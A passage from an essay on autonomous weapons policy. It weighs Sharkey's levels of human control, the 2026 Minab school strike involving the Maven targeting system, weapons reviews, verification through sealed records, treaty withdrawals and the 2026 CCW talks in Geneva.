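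In the 2018 paper he explains it with a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People use fast, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle and slow, deliberate reasoning to make a diplomatic decision. Stress or hurry easily disrupts the slow kind. When people use the fast kind, they settle ambiguous cases without feeling doubt, invent intentions to fit what they see, tend to believe suggestions, and ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for an enemy, though a quick look around would have shown that he was protecting his goats from a wolf.

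The only weapons experiment Sharkey describes there is a study M. L. Cummings published in 2006 of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight and deciding how to allocate them. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at Level 3 became significantly less accurate, though Sharkey does not say by how much. The finding suggests that approval is a weak safeguard when the computer has made a mistake. However, allocating missiles is a different task from recognising a farmer, and Sharkey's account does not show whether more time would have helped.

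That question may explain why Sharkey changed his verdict on Level 3, although he doesn't discuss the change. He rejected Level 3 in February 2014, said in March that it could be acceptable with adequate time for deliberation, and rejected it again in 2018. The March position seems easier to defend. If operators accept bad suggestions because they are rushed, an officer with an hour and other sources of information is in a much better position than one with the 45 seconds reported for Project Maven. The stricter verdict would be justified if officers accept bad suggestions even when they have plenty of time.

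Sharkey illustrates Level 4 with the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three airmen. He dates this to 2004, but it happened during the 2003 invasion. He blames the need for operators to veto attacks quickly. The example complicates his exception for fixed defensive weapons, because Patriot defends against missiles and Schmitt lists it among the autonomous weapons that US forces had long operated under human supervision. Sharkey and Brehm admit that people supervising such defences can do little more than switch them on and off. Sharkey's five levels do not account for weapons that are tolerable because of their location and targets.

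Sharkey also uses the research to answer defenders who cite disasters caused by people. In his ICRC paper, he argues that the people who failed may have been given a job that humans are psychologically ill-suited to do. If so, dividing the work better between people and machines might prevent the next mistake without removing the person.

### Whether launching a weapon is control

Defenders can object that even Level 5 involves human control, because people set the weapon's limits beforehand. Schmitt cites the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, for the view that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. A commander who chooses the valley, the type of target and the three hours has controlled a good deal before the weapon takes off.

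Sharkey and Brehm anticipated this. They pointed out that "human control" might mean no more than pressing a button or programming a weapon for a mission, and they wanted states to define the term. The commander of the valley mission did not have enough control under Sharkey's conditions, because his picture of the valley was hours old and he could not react when the farmer arrived.

The objection is stronger for short attacks in empty places. Suppose a naval officer is watching four enemy warships on an otherwise empty sea. He launches a missile that will select one of them within two minutes, and he can abort it. He knows the situation, has had time to think, and could respond to a change. He seems to meet all of Sharkey's conditions, yet the attack falls under Level 5 because the program selects the target. Ordinary artillery, however, fails the condition that a person must be able to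 stop an attack, because the crew cannot call back a shell. The conditions look like a better test than the levels, though Sharkey would need to relax the one about stopping attacks.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The death toll is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, while the American broadcaster KEYT cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

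US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggested which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site, and quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. If so, Minab is relevant to Sharkey's warning that a person may approve an attack without really controlling it, but it is not an example of full autonomy.

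The most consistent explanation for the attack is old intelligence. Human Rights Watch's March statement, *Iran* (2026), cites early findings from a US military investigation that the attack relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch considers this a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to KEYT, the military believed the site was an Iranian naval base, and an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

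Accounts differ on what part the software played. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources and notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was already on file. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) blames the AI in its headline, but the unreleased Pentagon review it describes reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed.

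The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the targeting software carried alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck it for the sake of "expediency". Automation bias would explain why people accepted a recommendation to strike the site, but not why they disregarded the computer's warnings. Haste explains both, and Sharkey's conditions for human control require enough time to deliberate. Former officials quoted by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, similarly say that the systems largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

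Slower human control might not have been enough, since an officer who spent an hour on the same old file could still have approved the strike. He would have needed to check other sources, and Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings showed the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts conclude that more automation is needed, such as a program that compares targets with public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. Sharkey might not welcome that conclusion, but such a program would fit his scale if the person then had time to investigate.

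Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that in September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That conclusion is compatible with the outdated intelligence, because someone may have aimed at the building believing it belonged to the base. The finding is not legally binding, and the US government rejected it.

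Schmitt's account implies that there should be people to investigate, starting with whoever ignored the warnings and whoever approved the target. The military investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. When people take part in the decision to attack, a court has someone to question, but a government can still withhold the evidence or decline to bring a case.

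## Weapons reviews, the arms race and whether a ban could work

Courts act only after people have died, and a government can withhold evidence. Both sides therefore also want earlier checks, which they call verification. This can mean an army testing whether a weapon will behave lawfully, or inspectors checking whether states are keeping a treaty. A weapon could pass every test and still be banned by a treaty.

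### Whether a review can show that a weapon is lawful

Defenders of existing law rely on the Article 36 review, a state's own legal check of a new weapon. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman argued that a government lawyer must be able to test each system to learn what it can and cannot do, and in what conditions. The lawyer could then approve a weapon for use against submarines and forbid it in towns. Early weapons could follow rules simple enough to test, such as never firing when the sensors detect a person within a set distance of the target. Reviews can also stop a weapon. Anderson and Waxman report that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, describes the Pentagon's approach as legal review combined with proof that the weapon works as advertised where commanders intend to use it.

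Sharkey asked in 2012 why, if Article 36 was enough, no state had yet determined whether the law prohibits autonomous robots in some or all circumstances. This is weaker evidence against relying on Article 36 than it looks, because the article obliges a state to review each new weapon it studies, develops or acquires, but not to rule on a whole category or publish the result. A state that had said nothing might have approved such a weapon, rejected one or never considered the matter.

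But outsiders who cannot tell these possibilities apart have little reason to trust the reviews. Sharkey and Brehm wanted states to explain how their reviews ensure that people keep real control of an attack. Anderson and Waxman also wanted more openness and urged the United States to resist its "natural impulses toward secrecy". The disclosure they proposed is voluntary, though, so a government can stop sharing when a result embarrasses it.

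Sharkey also thought reviews might come too late, because a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it. An army could spend years building a machine that finds and follows people, then add a missile at the end. His example is the Predator drone, which the United States armed in February 2001. Legally, a surveillance robot with a missile is a new weapon, and Article 36 applies as soon as a state begins to study one. But in practice, a lawyer who has to recommend scrapping a finished fleet will face far more pressure than one reviewing an early design. Sharkey wanted legal advice early enough to halt costly programmes, and Anderson and Waxman agree with him on this.

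Software makes reviews even harder to time. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for Sharkey's committee, ICRAC, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets and waits only for a person's signal. They write that making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A review of the earlier version would provide little information about the later one, so the state would need to review the weapon again after every important change.

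Sharkey and Brehm's deeper objection is that nobody can predict how complex software will react in all circumstances, especially when an enemy is trying to jam, hack or trick it. Suppose engineers run 300 trials and the weapon never attacks a civilian vehicle. If its true error rate were one in 100, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But they can be confident only about conditions like those in the trials. If the enemy discovers that a heated metal plate makes a farm truck look like a tank, he can put plates on every truck in the district to draw fire away from his armour. Most of the weapon's attacks might then be on civilian trucks, even though it attacked none in the trials.

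A defender can reply that enemies fool pilots too, and that the law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect foresight. No weapon is predictable in all circumstances, so Sharkey and Brehm's standard is too strict as worded. Their point about the enemy still holds in a weaker form, because a trick that fools one copy of a program will fool every copy until engineers fix the program. The dangers that Anderson and Waxman themselves list include situations the programmers failed to test for and unexpected interactions between autonomous systems. More testing would reduce the number of surprises, but it wouldn't catch tricks the testers failed to anticipate.

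### Why Anderson and Waxman expected a ban to fail

Anderson and Waxman made their fuller case against a ban after Sharkey's article appeared. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they wrote that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably enter the battlefield. That essay was not mainly about a ban because Human Rights Watch had not yet launched its campaign, according to *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), an Opinio Juris blog post announcing the essay's successor. The 2013 essay is subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can".

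Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomy will arrive in small steps. A small armed robot might scout ahead of infantry in a town, detect enemy weapons and fire only if a soldier approves. The next version fires unless the soldier objects. A later one fires on its own and needs permission only when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a certain level. An army would have a practical reason for each change, such as an enemy who jams the radio link or fights too fast for people to respond. Anderson and Waxman think states will never agree on which step a treaty should forbid.

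Anderson and Waxman also doubt that the states most likely to build the weapons would accept limits. States that did accept limits could cheat, since civilian industries use much of the same technology. Like Schmitt, they warn that a ban might prevent the use of weapons that would have spared civilians. They later called a pre-emptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous".

The argument from small steps is weaker than its proponents suggest. Laws often draw lines across gradual scales, as speed limits do, and a ban could draw its line at one of Sharkey's levels of control. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty could list simple devices, such as heat-seeking missiles, that do not count as autonomous, and exempt supervised defences against incoming projectiles. Governments would argue over the list, as they do over most treaties. The leading military powers' unwillingness to accept a ban is a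 much more serious obstacle.

Anderson and Waxman wanted norms to develop gradually instead of a ban. The United States would work out standards for its own weapons, explain them publicly and persuade its partners to adopt them, until any state that ignored them faced diplomatic consequences. They wanted this to start at once, before engineers settled on designs that would be hard to change. Washington later tried something similar. More than fifty states have endorsed its non-binding 2023 political declaration on the military use of AI, but Russia and China have not. Voluntary norms may be easier to agree on than a treaty, but so far they have failed to bring in some of the states that a treaty might also fail to include.

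### Checking a ban on software

A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether an armed drone needs a person's permission to fire. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible" and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive, so they propose checking attacks instead of software.

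Suppose an operator selects a truck and orders a drone to fire. Her console saves what she saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes identifying her and her commander. A computer then reduces the record to a short code called a hash. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, its hash will no longer match the original. A sealed device on the console, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order. It also sends them to a second box on the drone, which logs when the weapon fires.

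The state keeps the record, and international inspectors collect only the hashes, from which they can learn nothing about the attack. If another country later alleges that the drone acted alone, the inspectors can ask for the record and compute its hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack. If the drone's box shows that the drone fired without an earlier order from a console, the state has to explain why.

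Such records could have helped settle a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. According to Lawfare, a UN report alleged in March 2021 that one had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya, and the head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used it that way. A sealed record could have shown whether a person gave the order to attack, if the drone's users had joined the treaty and kept the boxes working.

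The scheme would not stop a state from hiding an autonomous mode and saving it for a major war, when it might no longer care what inspectors thought. Gubrud and Altmann reply that a militarily useful system needs extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. Their companion piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds routine inspections of factories and bases, and national intelligence. Their case is less reassuring now than it was in 2013, because engineers can do much of their testing in simulation and then install the software on cheap drones.

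A valid record also doesn't show that the operator thought about the attack. An operator who approved every suggestion within a second would still leave a valid record, although an inspector might see from the video how little time she took. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine recognition. That is stricter than Sharkey's scale, which may allow a program to suggest targets, and it seems to rule out the way US forces use Maven.

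The two authors consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at ordinary military targets, but accept that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger ones. Altmann still defends the approach, arguing in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that secure records can help prove that a person controlled an attack. So ICRAC has a plausible way to investigate a suspicious strike, but a much weaker way to detect secret preparations.

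Some treaties work without inspectors. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, and described those agreements as fragile. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though neither ban has compliance measures. However, armies gave up little under the laser ban and would give up much more by renouncing a weapon that might decide a war.

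### Sharkey's arms-race argument

Sharkey expects that if one state gains a strong military advantage from autonomous weapons, others will copy it, especially those in danger of losing a war. Out of military necessity, he argues, those states will use the weapons "ready or not", before testing is finished. He concludes that states need an explicit ban before the arms race gets that far.

Sharkey compares the likely legal outcome for armed autonomous robots with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the state's survival at stake. Sharkey imagines a court saying the same of armed autonomous robots. He thinks a state would release such robots long before its survival was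 in doubt, because the robots seem a lesser evil than nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons shows how a general rule can become uncertain in an emergency, when a state most wants to break it. It is less useful for predicting what states will do, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though it is unsettled whether the rule holds in such an emergency. Fear of retaliation is probably one reason, and a cheap armed drone creates much less of that fear.

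Anderson and Waxman describe a similar arms race. They expect someone to build and sell a weapon that attacks whoever is shooting and ignores civilians nearby, which would be much easier to make than a lawful weapon. Law-abiding states would refuse to copy it, but might need faster and more autonomous defences to survive it. Anderson and Waxman expect a ban to fail partly because of this pressure, which Sharkey gives as the reason to have one.

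Sharkey's view that a losing state will use whatever works is awkward for his proposed ban, because such a state may ignore a treaty as readily as its own test results. His proposal partly addresses this problem by banning development as well as use, since a government cannot quickly deploy a weapon that nobody has designed. But a state that already has armed drones and good software might be able to develop one quickly.

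### What happened to the landmine and cluster munition treaties

Sharkey found little in existing agreements to slow the arms race. The Missile Technology Control Regime, then a voluntary arrangement among 34 countries, restricted the export, but not the use, of uncrewed aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. He preferred the model of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which coalitions of campaigners had promoted. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Even so, he wrote in 2012, there had been "little substantial use" of either weapon since, and the bans might eventually become customary law.

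Anderson and Waxman acknowledged in 2013 that many people considered the mine treaty a success, but called it an exception. When a new weapon greatly helps one side, they argued, others usually adopt it and prohibitions on it erode, as happened with submarines and military aircraft. They conceded that the ban on poison gas had largely survived.

Later events have weakened Sharkey's example. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has also fired cluster munitions, and the United States supplied it with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice of leaving the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty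 during the war.

These withdrawals follow the pattern in Sharkey's arms-race argument. A state outside the treaty used the weapon, and frightened neighbours decided that they could not do without it. They left openly, following the treaty's procedure, so better inspections would not have kept them in. ICRAC's sealed records address secret cheating, but they would not stop a government from openly leaving because its neighbour never joined.

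The treaties have survived the withdrawals, and more than 150 states, most of which do not border Russia, still belong to the mine treaty. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) still cited mines as a precedent for new law on autonomous weapons. But the withdrawals show that a ban can change most states' behaviour for decades and still fail where war seems likely. A ban on autonomous weapons may face that problem sooner, since armies expect more from them than from mines.

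### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the UN weapons convention, the CCW, first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. Eighty-seven countries attended and five called for a ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. US officials thought such talk was premature. Waxman, who spoke at the meeting, said afterwards that many states recognised existing law as "a robust framework" for new weapons.

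By the review conference of November 2026, opinion had moved a long way towards Sharkey's position. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the parties agreed to two more years of discussion to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit themselves to binding rules.

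*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia refused to accept the verb "negotiate". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed during the last night. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, however, called the mandate to begin drafting an instrument "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced by Ziegler.

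Anderson and Waxman predicted that limits would find little support among the states most likely to build the weapons, and the conduct of Russia and the United States supports that prediction. The talks seem to have stopped because the parties disagreed about whether to negotiate binding rules at all, not because of definitions, which Anderson and Waxman had expected to be an insurmountable problem. Whether a ban would hold once adopted is still untested.

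Sharkey had also predicted difficulty in the CCW, but his reason was that robots are not weapons until someone arms them. The arms race he warned of has begun but has not yet reached the stage he feared most. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not widely. The delay makes his warning that states had only a limited time to act look more justified, and Brazil's ambassador told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

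Willing governments negotiated the mine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW after talks within it had failed to produce a ban. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do the same to avoid the Russian and American veto. But Russia and the United States would probably not join, and governments on Russia's border would then have to decide whether to give up a weapon that Russia had kept.
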